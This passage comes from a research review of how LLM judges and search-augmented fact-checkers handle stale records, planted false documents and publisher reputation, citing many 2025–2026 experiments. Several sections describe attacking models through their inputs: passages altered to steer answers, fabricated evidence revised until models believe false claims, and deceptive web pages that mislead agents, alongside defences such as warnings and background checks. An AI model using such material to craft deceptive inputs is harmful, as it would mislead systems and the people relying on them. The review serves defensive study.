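Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing the two together. They argue that a judge that weighed both would have no reason to flag more decoys after the warning, because the record was right about them. But the judge couldn't know the record was right about the decoys. If a record omits some replacements, "in force" is weaker evidence for every document on it, and even a careful judge would flag more decoys. The better evidence for a switch is that false alarms returned almost exactly to their earlier levels, though the numbers are small.

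Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how many gaps the record has. Suppose that a judge reviews 40 answers that cite replaced documents missing from the record, and 300 that cite documents with an update that are still in force. At GPT-5.5's rates, it would make these errors:

without the warning: 40 × 15/24 = 25 missed faults and no false alarms

with the warning: 40 × 1/24 ≈ 2 missed faults and 300 × 8/48 = 50 false alarms

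The warning would roughly double the number of errors, from 25 to 52. If the record had 120 gaps instead of 40, the warning would reduce errors from 75 to 55. Even with 40 gaps, a developer might want the warning if passing an outdated citation does more harm than a false alarm.

Warnings have had mixed results elsewhere. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed judges a low score supposedly from an earlier reviewer. This lowered GPT-4.1's scores for one summary by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.46 when the prompt told it to disregard the earlier score. But the instruction worked when GPT-4.1 judged whether marketing messages followed the rules. A wrong earlier label cut its accuracy by 7.8 points without the instruction and had no measurable effect with it.

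*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions. Labelling altered search results "Low" in reliability reduced the share of wrong answers that models adopted only from 75.4% to 70.3%, and an instruction to verify conflicting results reduced it to 70.0%. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on European Union law and allowed them to discount any text that seemed misleading. GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy still fell from 62.6% without any legal text to 13.4% with subtly altered legal texts.

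The warning in the RFC experiment may have worked better because it named a specific defect and the judge had the newer document to check against. The models in the other two tests had little besides their own knowledge to check the altered texts against.

A separate check may be more dependable than a warning. Liu and Gao had a model compare each note with the code in a separate call, then showed the auditing model which notes had failed. For one model, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring and did not lower it when they were true. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant. A search-augmented judge could similarly check each page against the other results before giving a verdict, though this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

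### Similar titles as evidence of replacement

From the texts alone, the judges mostly caught replacements where the old and new RFCs had nearly identical titles. This was true of 33 of the 48 replacements. Gemma caught 29 of these 33 but only 2 of the 15 with different titles. Claude caught 30 of the 33 and 7 of the 15. Every decoy that any judge flagged also had a title almost identical to that of the RFC that updated it.

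This suggests that the judges treated resemblance as evidence of replacement. They considered more than titles, because they flagged only 6 to 9 of the 33 decoys with near-identical titles. Replacements usually repeat much more of the old abstract than updates do. For pairs with near-identical titles, the median similarity between abstracts was 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for decoys, on a scale where 1 means identical. A judge could therefore separate most replacements from updates by comparing the wording of the abstracts.

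The judges had little else to use, since the researchers had removed the sentences announcing each replacement. The judges could also have remembered some replacements from training. But hiding the document numbers in the pilot changed the three strongest judges' results by at most two catches out of 24, so they weren't simply recalling numbers.

Resemblance between two RFCs is good evidence that the newer one updates or replaces the older, but this may not hold for other kinds of documents. An amendment can look nothing like the contract it changes, and an announcement that PayPal has appointed Enrique Lores as CEO may not resemble an old profile of his predecessor, Alex Chriss. A judge that does well on RFCs could miss both changes.

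Some of the false alarms are also debatable. All four judges flagged RFC 6810, which describes how internet routers receive certain security data, because RFC 8210 defines a newer version of the same protocol. The index lists RFC 8210 as an update, so the older document is still in force, but someone asking which document specifies the protocol might well want the newer one. *Definition of new tags for relations between RFCs* (Kuehlewind and Krishnan, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, says that the "Updates" tag is poorly defined and that RFCs use it for several purposes.

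### From a record to a web page

The experiment covers one collection of technical documents, and the judges read abstracts rather than full texts. Only 36 different replacements were missing from the record across the two random sets. Shah and colleagues gave the judges the record and both documents, so the judges never had to search.

A live search could make the problem worse, because the newer page may not appear in the results. But a web page usually appears among several others and without a heading like "amendment record lookup", so a judge might give it less weight. The size of the drop therefore doesn't transfer to web search, but the same kind of error is plausible. A company's leadership page that still names a former chief executive is like the record with a missing replacement, because it looks official and nothing on it shows that anything has changed.

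The IETF publishes RFCs in several formats. The web version has a header that lists any later RFC that replaced the document, but the plain-text version can't show this because its contents are fixed at publication. A judge that opened the plain-text copy of RFC 6312 would be reading a genuine document from an authoritative publisher, with no sign that RFC 6342 had replaced it a month later. Developers can avoid this problem by having the judge open the web version.

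For records and pages without such a header, it may help to tell the judge when someone last checked them for changes, though the RFC experiment did not test this. Shah and colleagues removed replacements at random, but they note that the gaps in real records can follow a pattern, as when the most recent amendments are missing. If the judge knew the date of the last check, it could rely on the record for earlier changes and search for later ones, which might avoid some of the false alarms that a general warning brings back.

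## False documents: experiments with planted errors

The documents in the RFC experiment were genuine, and only the record describing them was wrong. Other researchers have planted false or irrelevant documents in the prompt. Because they choose the documents, their experiments show how strongly a bad page can affect a model that reads it, but not how often a search would return one.

### Judges with the wrong document

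In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied only the material that a judge could see. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that AI assistants wrote from retrieved passages and in which people marked the errors. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that its passages didn't say, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge reviewed the answer three times without the passages and found nothing wrong, but caught the error when it could see them.

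In the wrong-document test, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received a genuine document that was unrelated to the answer under review. It was the source for a different answer, of the same type and length. The judge listed each apparent error with the passage from the answer and a reason. It reviewed each answer three times, and the researchers combined the lists, so the totals are higher than a single review would give.

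| Document shown to the judge | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| Source for a different answer | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| True source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

The wrong document raised false complaints by 69%, from 12.4 to 20.9. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first figure comes from 100 error-free answers and the second from 50.

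The judge also found more real errors with the wrong document, which Kumar and colleagues had not predicted. They think it simply complained about more of the text, and some complaints happened to land on errors. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that each complaint has the same independent chance of hitting a given error, and that complaints rose by 69% on the answers with errors too. The judge missed 39.3% of errors without a document, so it would now miss:

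0.393^(20.9/12.4) ≈ 0.21

It would therefore find about 79% of the errors by complaining more, with no improvement in aim. It actually found 76%.

The true source helped in both respects, but the size of the gain in errors found depends on the scoring. A small language model decided whether each complaint identified a marked error. Under a stricter rule based on quotations, a larger run showed no gain from the source. The benefit is clearer in a separate test on 1,100 claims with human labels, which did not require matching complaints to errors. In that test, the right document raised the same judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) from 0.575 to 0.795, where chance is 0.5.

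Even with the true source, the judge made 7.5 complaints about answers in which people had found nothing wrong. A judge that gives one verdict per claim may make fewer such complaints and may be less affected by a wrong document.

Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the true source was also present. Adding ten of them to the true source lowered the share of errors found from 92.3% to 87.3%. Irrelevant pages are probably most harmful to a search-augmented judge when the search fails to find a relevant one.

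A correct document can also lead a judge to flag correct text as wrong. In a test on news summaries, the judge flagged 31% of correct sentences as errors when it had the original article. When the researchers added a good human-written summary, it flagged 70%. Any summary leaves things out, and the judge seems to have treated details missing from the added summary as errors. But on questions with a single right answer, adding the reference answer improved the verdicts.

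All of these documents made the judge more likely to reject correct text. A false page that agrees with a wrong answer would have the opposite effect, but Kumar and colleagues did not test judges on that. They tested two answering models on 500 questions, and both were less accurate with an irrelevant document than with a false one. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6% correctly with no document, 32.8% with a plausible false answer presented as fact, and 20.4% with a document about something else. For the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 31.6%, 35.8% and 20.0%.

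### One false statement in the evidence

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 question-answering systems. They first asked each system the questions without documents and noted which ones it got right. They then supplied passages in which they had changed one statement to support a particular wrong answer, such as "Uncharted" instead of "Tomb Raider". They counted a correct answer as replaced if the system now gave that wrong answer.

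The researchers instructed the system either to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken, or to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts. They placed the false statement near the beginning, middle or end of its passage.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers replaced on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Systems | Trust documents: beginning | Middle | End | Prefer own knowledge: beginning | Middle | End |
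|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models used through an API | 20.3 | 20.2 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| Four small open-weight models | 34.5 | 34.1 | 42.5 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Four models trained to search | 47.7 | 44.2 | 52.2 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 40.1 |

Every system gave up more correct answers when told to trust the documents. The average difference was between 10.9 and 13.5 percentage points across TriviaQA and two other question sets. GPT-5.6 gave up 20.3% of its correct trivia answers when told to trust the documents and 8.3% under the other instruction. Without documents, it answered 912 of 1,000 English medical exam questions correctly. After seeing false passages, it gave up about 195 of those answers when told to trust the documents and 89 under the other instruction.

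The models trained to search were the easiest to mislead under either instruction. This is a concern for LLM judges, which do similar work. However, Zhou and colleagues caution that the models also differ in other ways, so the training may not be the cause.

A false statement was most misleading, on average, at the end of a passage. In a follow-up with two models and 300 questions, moving it from the middle to the end raised the replacement rate by 10.9 points for one model and 9.6 for the other when the models were told to trust the documents. Under the other instruction, the differences were too uncertain to establish an effect.

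With unaltered passages, average accuracy on TriviaQA differed by no more than a point between the two instructions in each group, so letting models disregard documents had little effect on accuracy. But most answers to these trivia questions probably changed little after the models' training. For the claim about PayPal's chief executive, a model that preferred its own knowledge might reject a current page because that knowledge was outdated.

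### False details in legal texts

Molfetta and colleagues also tested answering models, using multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly when given no text, 97.5% when given the true laws and 14.0% when given altered ones. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the altered texts steered the model towards wrong answers instead of merely confusing it.

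Altering only part of the legal text caused most of the drop in GPT-OSS 20B's score. The model scored 88.4% with the true laws, 35.7% with a fifth of the text altered, and 14.8% with all of it altered.

The models that made the best use of true texts were often misled most by false ones. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, improved only from 46.7% to 68.0% with the true laws, but with the altered ones it scored 31.8%, the highest of the seven models.

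Molfetta and colleagues argue that models are especially vulnerable to altered texts in law, where the right answer depends on which authority applies. Their comparison with medicine only partly supports this. GPT-OSS 120B resisted altered medical texts better than altered laws, scoring 54.8% against 13.4%, but four of the seven models scored lower with the medical texts.

### When false evidence becomes more persuasive

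*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate their belief in false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The models rated each claim alone and then with fabricated evidence, which the researchers revised over several rounds to make it more persuasive. Rating a claim is closer to judging than answering a question is, although the models were not grading another model's answer.

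The table shows average belief in the most subtle of the false claims.

| Model | Claim alone | First draft of evidence | After one revision | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

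First drafts of the false documents had little effect and made GPT-5 more sceptical, but a single revision moved every model from disbelief to past 3, the midpoint of the scale. A judge that passes a test with clumsy forgeries could therefore still fail with better ones. Reasoning before answering made Qwen-turbo more likely to believe the false documents, perhaps because the model reasoned from the evidence without checking it.

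Wan and colleagues report that belief rose by 93.0% on average. The average rise was about 1.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The percentage makes the rise sound larger than it is because the scale starts at 1, so a move from 1 to 2 counts as a 100% rise.

Some increase in belief is also reasonable, because human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible and each prompt contained only evidence in favour of the claim. A careful reader who couldn't look anything up might have become less sceptical too.

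The proposed remedy, Deceptive Intent Shielding, has another model read the evidence first, infer what it is meant to make the reader believe, and add a warning. This lowered belief by 8.4% to 40.9% on average, depending on the models involved. GPT-4.1's warnings reduced GPT-5's belief in the subtle claims from 3.91 to 2.81, which undid 56% of the increase the evidence had caused. GPT-5's own warnings undid 27%. GPT-4.1 had an advantage because it had also written the false evidence.

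These results cover only false claims, so they don't show whether the warnings would also make a judge doubt good evidence. They might, since a note about reprints in the experiment on copied news made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true claims as well as false ones. In a check on whether a model could detect the intent behind the fabricated evidence, GPT-5 labelled about 99% of it as directly or indirectly supporting its claim. But genuine evidence also supports its claim, so this check doesn't show that a model can tell fabricated evidence from genuine evidence.

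### When judges ignore what they are given

Lee and colleagues found that judges erred in the other direction. In their test with wrong reference answers, accuracy measures how often judges followed the reference. A judge that correctly rejected a false answer was marked wrong if that answer matched the false reference.

The judges were much more likely to ignore an absurd reference than a plausible one. On science questions, Llama 3.3 70B followed the reference in 36.2% of cases when the reference was a random answer from the same question set, and in 78.8% when it was a believable alternative. When the wrong reference matched the judge's own answer, the rate of following it hardly fell. The judges could evidently follow the instruction, but they overrode it when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training.

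The models also held more firmly to facts that never change than to facts that change quickly. A stronger instruction to follow the reference helped only partly, reducing GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on science questions with random wrong references from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points with random references but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible wrong ones. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B followed random references 85.2% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the non-reasoning version.

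Memory can mislead a judge even without a conflicting document. In another of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge with no source wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it could see the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. The question may have prompted it to recall an answer and reject anything different. The wording of the prompts also differed, so this explanation is uncertain.

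### Choosing between evidence and memory

Together, these experiments suggest that a judge is more likely to follow a document if it is plausible, the judge knows little about the subject and the prompt includes an instruction to trust the evidence. A judge that relies on plausibility may accept a well-made false page and reject a true report of a surprising change.

A simple model shows why neither habit is always right. Suppose that a claim is either true or false, that a page is right about it with probability e and the judge's memory with probability m, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, exactly one is right, and the chance that it is the page is:

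e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)]

When a page conflicts with the judge's memory, the judge should follow the page if it is more likely to be right than memory is. For an established scientific fact, memory might be right 95% of the time and a typical page 90%. If they conflict, the page has a 32% chance of being right. For a recent appointment, memory might be right only 40% of the time, and the same page would then have a 93% chance of being right in a conflict.

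A judge that always follows the page would be wrong on 10% of the scientific claims and 10% of the claims about appointments. One that always follows its memory would be wrong on 5% of the scientific claims and 60% of the claims about appointments. Using memory for scientific claims and the page for appointments would reduce the error rates to 5% and 10%, respectively.

A judge has to estimate both probabilities, which is difficult. Persuasive fabrication makes a page look more reliable than it is. Memory can be just as misleading when a fact has been stable for decades and then changes, as the Chevron doctrine did in 2024. A judge would have good reason to be confident about such a fact until it changed.

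### Planted documents and ordinary searches

None of these experiments measured what a live search returns. Zhou and colleagues switched live search off, and the other researchers supplied their own texts. Ordinary search results could be less harmful, because a false page usually appears beside others that may contradict it, or more harmful if several sites repeat the same false claim.

The damage also depends on how often false pages turn up. Suppose a judge would reach the right verdict from memory, but seeing a false page changes 20% of those verdicts, which is roughly GPT-5.6's rate when told to trust the documents. If 2% of searches return such a page, false pages would make 0.4% of the verdicts wrong. If 20% do, they would make 4% wrong. Even 0.4% is larger than the 0.3-point gap between the error rates that Aigazine reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5 Thinking. Finding out which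 search rate is closer to the truth would require an audit of live search results.

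## Choosing sources by reputation: publisher ratings and media background checks

Several groups have audited the pages that live search supplies to chat assistants. The audits did not cover judges, but some judges use the same search services. The results therefore suggest how often a judge might retrieve pages from unreliable publishers, and how much publisher ratings could help.

### What live search supplies

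*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested how four assistants with web search enabled responded to 100 claims. The claims came from published fact-checks on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local news. The researchers rated the cited publishers mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a volunteer-run website that scores news sources for accuracy and political bias. The citation percentages exclude unrated publishers.

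| Assistant | Citations to credible publishers | Citations to non-credible publishers | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

The assistants rarely cited non-credible publishers, but GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, so even a low rate produces many such citations across conversations. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

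These rates are only a rough guide. Most of the claims were false and already in circulation, so ordinary questions would probably turn up fewer bad sites. But fact-checkers had already written about every claim, and about 89% of conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site. A new false claim would have no fact-check to counter it. A citation to a disinformation site also doesn't prove that the page was wrong or that the assistant treated it as true.

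The model's settings also affected which pages it cited. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, 85.8% of its citations were credible, compared with 69.8% when it did not.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of questions, including shopping queries and trivia. It scores 3,996 sources from eight language models, Google and three search tools built for AI. Each page gets a mark from 1 to 5 for relevance, factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness, clear ownership, a named and qualified author, the site's authority and a readable layout. GPT-5's sources had the highest weighted score, at 89.1 out of 100. Google's scored 79.9, and those from the search tool Tavily scored lowest, at 78.3.

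Freshness had almost no correlation with any other measure, including authority. If that is right, choosing a respected site does little to protect a judge from outdated pages. However, a language model assigned the marks, and it was least accurate on freshness, with errors large enough to hide a weak correlation. On 45 pages that two graduate students also graded, its freshness marks were off by 0.91 points on average, compared with 0.37 for factual accuracy.

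The results may also help explain why SAGE, the judge described earlier, agreed less with human graders when it used Tavily. Tavily's pages scored 0.40 points lower than Google's on relevance but 0.39 higher on freshness, with little difference in authority. That points to off-topic pages more than outdated or disreputable ones, although the two studies used different questions. (One of the SourceBench researchers works for Gensee, whose search tool came third overall and first among the three AI search tools.)

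NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit in *Politico* on 25 September 2026. It tested seven chatbots on election questions involving 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites. The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer described a site it cited as partisan.

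Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the differences between chatbots are uncertain. NewsGuard also sells a product meant to address the problem, a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini for $4.95 a month. Partisan sites can still be accurate. A campaign-funded site can report a candidate's voting record correctly, though a judge would have reason to look for a second source.

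A month earlier, NewsGuard had worked with the broadcaster NPR on another test, with a more reassuring result. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that they wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse.

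The two results are compatible because NewsGuard's election audit checked which sites the chatbots cited, while the test with NPR checked whether they repeated a falsehood. A chatbot can find a bad page and reject it. A judge might do the same, but it might also read pages that an assistant would discard. SourceBench left out pages that a language model visited but did not cite.

### Blocking publishers with poor ratings

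The simplest way to use reputation is to remove badly rated publishers before the model reads anything, as Trinh and colleagues do in their fact-checker.

After splitting a claim and dropping any parts that are matters of opinion, the system runs several Google searches on each remaining part, with ten results per search. It then looks up each publisher's MBFC ratings and applies this filter:

| Rating | Kept | Removed |
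|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Very high, high, mostly factual | Mixed, low, very low |
| Political bias or type | Least biased, left-centre, right-centre, pro-science | Left, right, extreme left, extreme right, questionable, satire, conspiracy-pseudoscience |

For each query, the system opens the top-ranked page that passes the filter and extracts the relevant passages from its full text. Another model then weighs the evidence and returns "supported" or "not supported". Contradictory or insufficient evidence counts as "not supported", so if the filter removes the only useful page, the system can reject a true claim.

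Trinh and colleagues list the categories that the filter accepts and report what share of links passed, but not how many pages fell into each category. On HoVer, a set of claims that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, only 9.6% of links passed for claims that combine two facts and 15.8% for claims that combine three. More than 86% passed on both FEVEROUS, which also draws on Wikipedia, and SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

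The researchers attribute the low figures to unreliable sources being more common. The figures may also be low because MBFC concentrates on news and political media, so many sites with details about films, athletes or small towns have no rating. For unrated sites, the system favours addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .org, long-established sites and, for scientific claims, sources indexed in Google Scholar or PubMed. The paper doesn't give the threshold for passing, so readers can't tell how many unrated sites the filter removed.

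It is also unclear whether the filter improved accuracy, because Trinh and colleagues never ran the system without it. They compared the whole system with FOLK, an earlier fact-checker that reads search snippets and does not assess publishers. Macro-F1 rose from 0.501 to 0.617 on HoVer claims with three facts, but only from 0.595 to 0.600 on those with two, where the filter removed the most links. On one group of FEVEROUS claims, it fell from 0.630 to 0.601. The new system also reads full pages and writes different queries, so these results are weak evidence of the filter's effect.

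### Media background checks

A rating reduces what is known about a publisher to a word or a number. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, proposed instead giving the model a short written account called a media background check. It covers matters such as who owns and funds the publisher, its political leaning and whether it has failed fact-checks. The idea comes from historians and journalists, who often have to use biased sources and so work out what each one is likely to distort.

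Schlichtkrull had seen a popular chatbot deny war crimes after relying on Syrian state news. A background check would have identified who ran the outlet. A generated check for the website Natural News states that its owner sells health supplements and that fact-checkers have flagged false stories about vaccines. A judge could then discount the site's vaccine claims in particular, which a general rating of "low" would not single out.

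To build a background check, a language model first lists information about the publisher from its training data. The system then runs seven standard Google searches on topics such as ownership and funding. A smaller model extracts answers from the results, and the language model adds them to the list a few at a time.

The generated checks miss most of what a human writer includes. Schlichtkrull compared them with MBFC's own reports and measured fact recall, the share of facts in the human report that the generated check agrees with. GPT-3.5 reached 22.7% from memory and 26.1% with search. The measure is noisy, since the human reports scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves, but that doesn't explain the size of the gap.

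Stronger models have barely helped. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) collected 21,921 web documents about 200 publishers, so that researchers can build checks from the same material without paying for searches. Of the eight models it tested with and without these documents, GPT-4o-mini had the best fact recall, at 29.9%. GPT-5-mini reached 27.8% but made fewer errors than the other models. The collection includes the pages that MBFC's writers had cited, where these were still available, so the low recall can't be due only to poor search results, and the models must also be failing to pick out the important information.

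Local newspapers had the worst results. Of 34 checks on local outlets, 71% scored at most 1 out of 3 for informativeness. In the check on *The Jackson Sun*, for instance, the model wrote that there was no public record of the paper failing a fact-check. Fact-checkers rarely examine such a small paper, so this is unsurprising, but a judge could mistake it for an endorsement. In the check on the television station NBC 10 Boston, the model wrote that it had found no notable failed fact-checks, but later added that the station had been an example of a news outlet distorting facts.

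Despite these gaps, the checks changed how a model answered. Schlichtkrull gave GPT-4 one of two conflicting web pages for each of ten questions, with and without a background check, and showed the answers to 11 researchers. The researchers preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the answer without it in 26. They also rated answers with checks as less misleading, scoring them 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58 for answers without checks.

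This is good evidence that background checks make answers more careful, but it doesn't show that they make verdicts more accurate, because nobody scored the answers as right or wrong. A user may appreciate a warning that a page comes from a state broadcaster, but a judge still has to decide whether the claim passes.

### Do ratings and background checks improve verdicts?

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about publishers' reputations helps models resolve conflicting evidence. One of their examples is the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A Google search returned pages from the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency that took opposite sides. A model that knew both publishers' reputations should have an advantage in such a case.

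Ge and colleagues turned 3,180 fact-checked claims into yes-or-no questions and retrieved the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 questions (19%), and people confirmed the conflict for 287 of these. Three small open-weight models then answered the questions using the five most relevant paragraphs, and the researchers tried using publisher information at different stages.

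The table shows accuracy on the 611 questions when the models answered directly, without explaining their reasoning first.

| Use of publisher information | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Remove publishers with low MBFC ratings | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Add an MBFC-based score to the ranking | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Show MBFC background text with each paragraph | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
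| Show MBFC text, or a generated check where MBFC has none | 75.0% | 79.1% | 80.0% |

Filtering sources by publisher rating made almost no difference to accuracy. When Ge and colleagues used generated background checks to extend the filter to unrated publishers, accuracy fell for all three models, by up to 4.3 points for Llama. The extended filter probably removed some good publishers, because their method of converting a written check into a high, medium or low rating was right only about 70% of the time on a standard test.

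Adding credibility to the ranking did harm. The formula was:

ranking score = relevance + 0.8 × credibility

Suppose that relevance and credibility both run from 0 to 1. A paragraph that directly addresses the claim, with relevance 0.9, from a publisher with credibility 0.3 scores 1.14. A paragraph that only touches on the subject, with relevance 0.5, from a publisher with credibility 0.9 scores 1.22, so the model gets a credible source that doesn't answer the question instead. Ge and colleagues add that removing doubtful sources can also remove the contrast the model needs to recognise misinformation.

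MBFC background text was the only approach that helped all three models, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. On the 287 questions where people had confirmed the conflict, the gain was 0.7 to 4.9 points. Ge and colleagues also mention a 10-point rise in F1 for Llama, but that gain does not appear in their results table. The benefit mostly disappeared when the models first had to reason through the contradictions, with the text changing accuracy by +0.5, −0.5 and +1.5 points.

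Despite these gains, only Mistral with background text beat a program that always answered "no". That program would have scored 79.5% because most of the claims were false, but it would have got every true claim wrong. On macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight, generated and MBFC text together raised Llama from 66.1% to 69.3% and Mistral from 70.8% to 73.5%.

So background text probably helps a little when sources conflict, at least for small models. Larger models might make better use of it, or might have already learned most of it in training. The task is similar to a judge's because the models had to decide whether a claim is true, but they weren't grading another model's answer.

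Some errors persisted even with the extra information. When three low-credibility sources contradicted one authoritative source, the models often sided with the majority. A short calculation shows why this is a mistake. Suppose that a good publisher is right about a claim 95% of the time and a poor one 60%, and that their errors are independent. If one good publisher disagrees with three poor ones, the chance that the good one is right is:

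0.95 × 0.4³ / (0.95 × 0.4³ + 0.05 × 0.6³) ≈ 0.85

If the three poor sources copied each other, the good publisher deserves even more trust.

### Checking the claim as well as the source

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues for examining publishers on security grounds. Most research on malicious web pages focuses on detecting hidden instructions, such as a command to transfer money. An attacker can get the same result with a plausible lie, such as the promise of a refund that will never come. Filters that search for instructions won't catch the lie, and its wording rarely shows that it is false, so the model has to look for outside evidence about both the claim and its source.

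A search on the claim and a search on its source can each catch errors that the other misses. After an earthquake, a fake charity can publish an appeal before anyone has written about it. A search on the claim then finds nothing, but a search on the organisation might show that it has no history. For the outdated article on PayPal's own website, only a search on the claim would expose the error.

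Schlichtkrull tested 19 models in 60 invented scenarios. In each, an AI agent had found a deceptive document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. Without help, the models included about 88% of the documents on average. This fell to 39% when they were given a sentence refuting the document's claim, 15% with a warning about the source, and 5% with both. For GPT-4.1, the four figures were 90%, 45%, 25% and 6.7%.

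The size of these effects depends heavily on the set-up. Every document was deceptive, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score, and the test can't show how many good documents the warnings would have led models to reject. Schlichtkrull also supplied the refutations and warnings, which a real system would have to find itself. The results from MEDIAREF suggest that such a system's background checks would often be vague. The agents were also choosing material for a summary, which is a looser task than giving a verdict.

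Checking every publisher and every claim would also be slow. At seven searches per publisher, a judge that read pages from five publishers would need 35 extra searches for one claim. Storing the background checks would avoid most of these searches, since the same publishers come up repeatedly. Schlichtkrull suggests using the full procedure only for claims where an error would matter most.

### Where reputation misleads

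**Unrated publishers.** MBFC covered almost 7,000 publishers in 2024, a small part of the web. Of 40 sources that Schlichtkrull used in experiments that year, MBFC had reports on 29, and 9 of those were incomplete or lacked crucial information. New sites are a particular problem because little has been written about them. *The Alaska Independent*, one of the partisan sites that look like local newspapers, registered its web address on 30 May 2026, and a local newspaper reported who was behind it on 7 August. A judge that searched in June would have found little information about the site. Blocking all unrated sites would exclude many good ones, but admitting them would let anyone get past the filter by registering a new address.

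**Specialist sources.** The page that settles a claim often comes from an organisation that no media rater would think to assess. The deciding sources in earlier sections included company announcements, drug labels and the index of internet standards. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that MBFC has limited coverage of specialist and international publishers. Their fallback rules would favour a .org address, which anyone can register, over PayPal's .com address, even for a claim about who runs PayPal.

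**Good publishers with wrong or old pages.** Ge and colleagues treat a publisher's credibility as fixed, though they note that it can vary by topic and over time. A newspaper with excellent political coverage may cover medical research carelessly. Its old articles also carry its current rating, even if the facts have changed since, so a judge needs the date as well as the rating. Suppose that in the calculation above the three poor sources are recent, but the good publisher's page predates a likely change and on its own has a 30% chance of being right today. Once the other sources are weighed, the chance that the good publisher is right falls from 85% to 11%.

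Any system built on MBFC reflects the opinions of MBFC's volunteers, who work for a US-based organisation. Trinh and colleagues' filter also removes publishers rated "left" or "right", even when MBFC considers their reporting highly factual. This could tilt the evidence on political claims towards centrist outlets without making it more accurate. Their searches were also set to the United States, which narrows the range of sources further.

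Asking ordinary people to rate publishers may not be better. Ge and colleagues' annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as neutral or credible, while the researchers say that experts consider about 30% of them unreliable. Asking a language model to rate publishers is also risky. When a model was asked whether the UK deficit had come down under the Conservatives, a generated background check described the blog Tax Research UK as highly reliable. The model followed it and answered no, contradicting data from the fact-checking charity Full Fact.

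A background check also relies on web pages that may be wrong, and checking those pages would mean searching for more pages that need checking too. Schlichtkrull answers that the method can only extend trust from sources the user already accepts. An LLM judge's developers have to choose those sources, and they should publish their choice with the results.

### Why some benchmarks exclude fact-checking sites

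By any measure of reputation, professional fact-checkers should rank near the top. Many tests of automated fact-checking nevertheless forbid models to read them.

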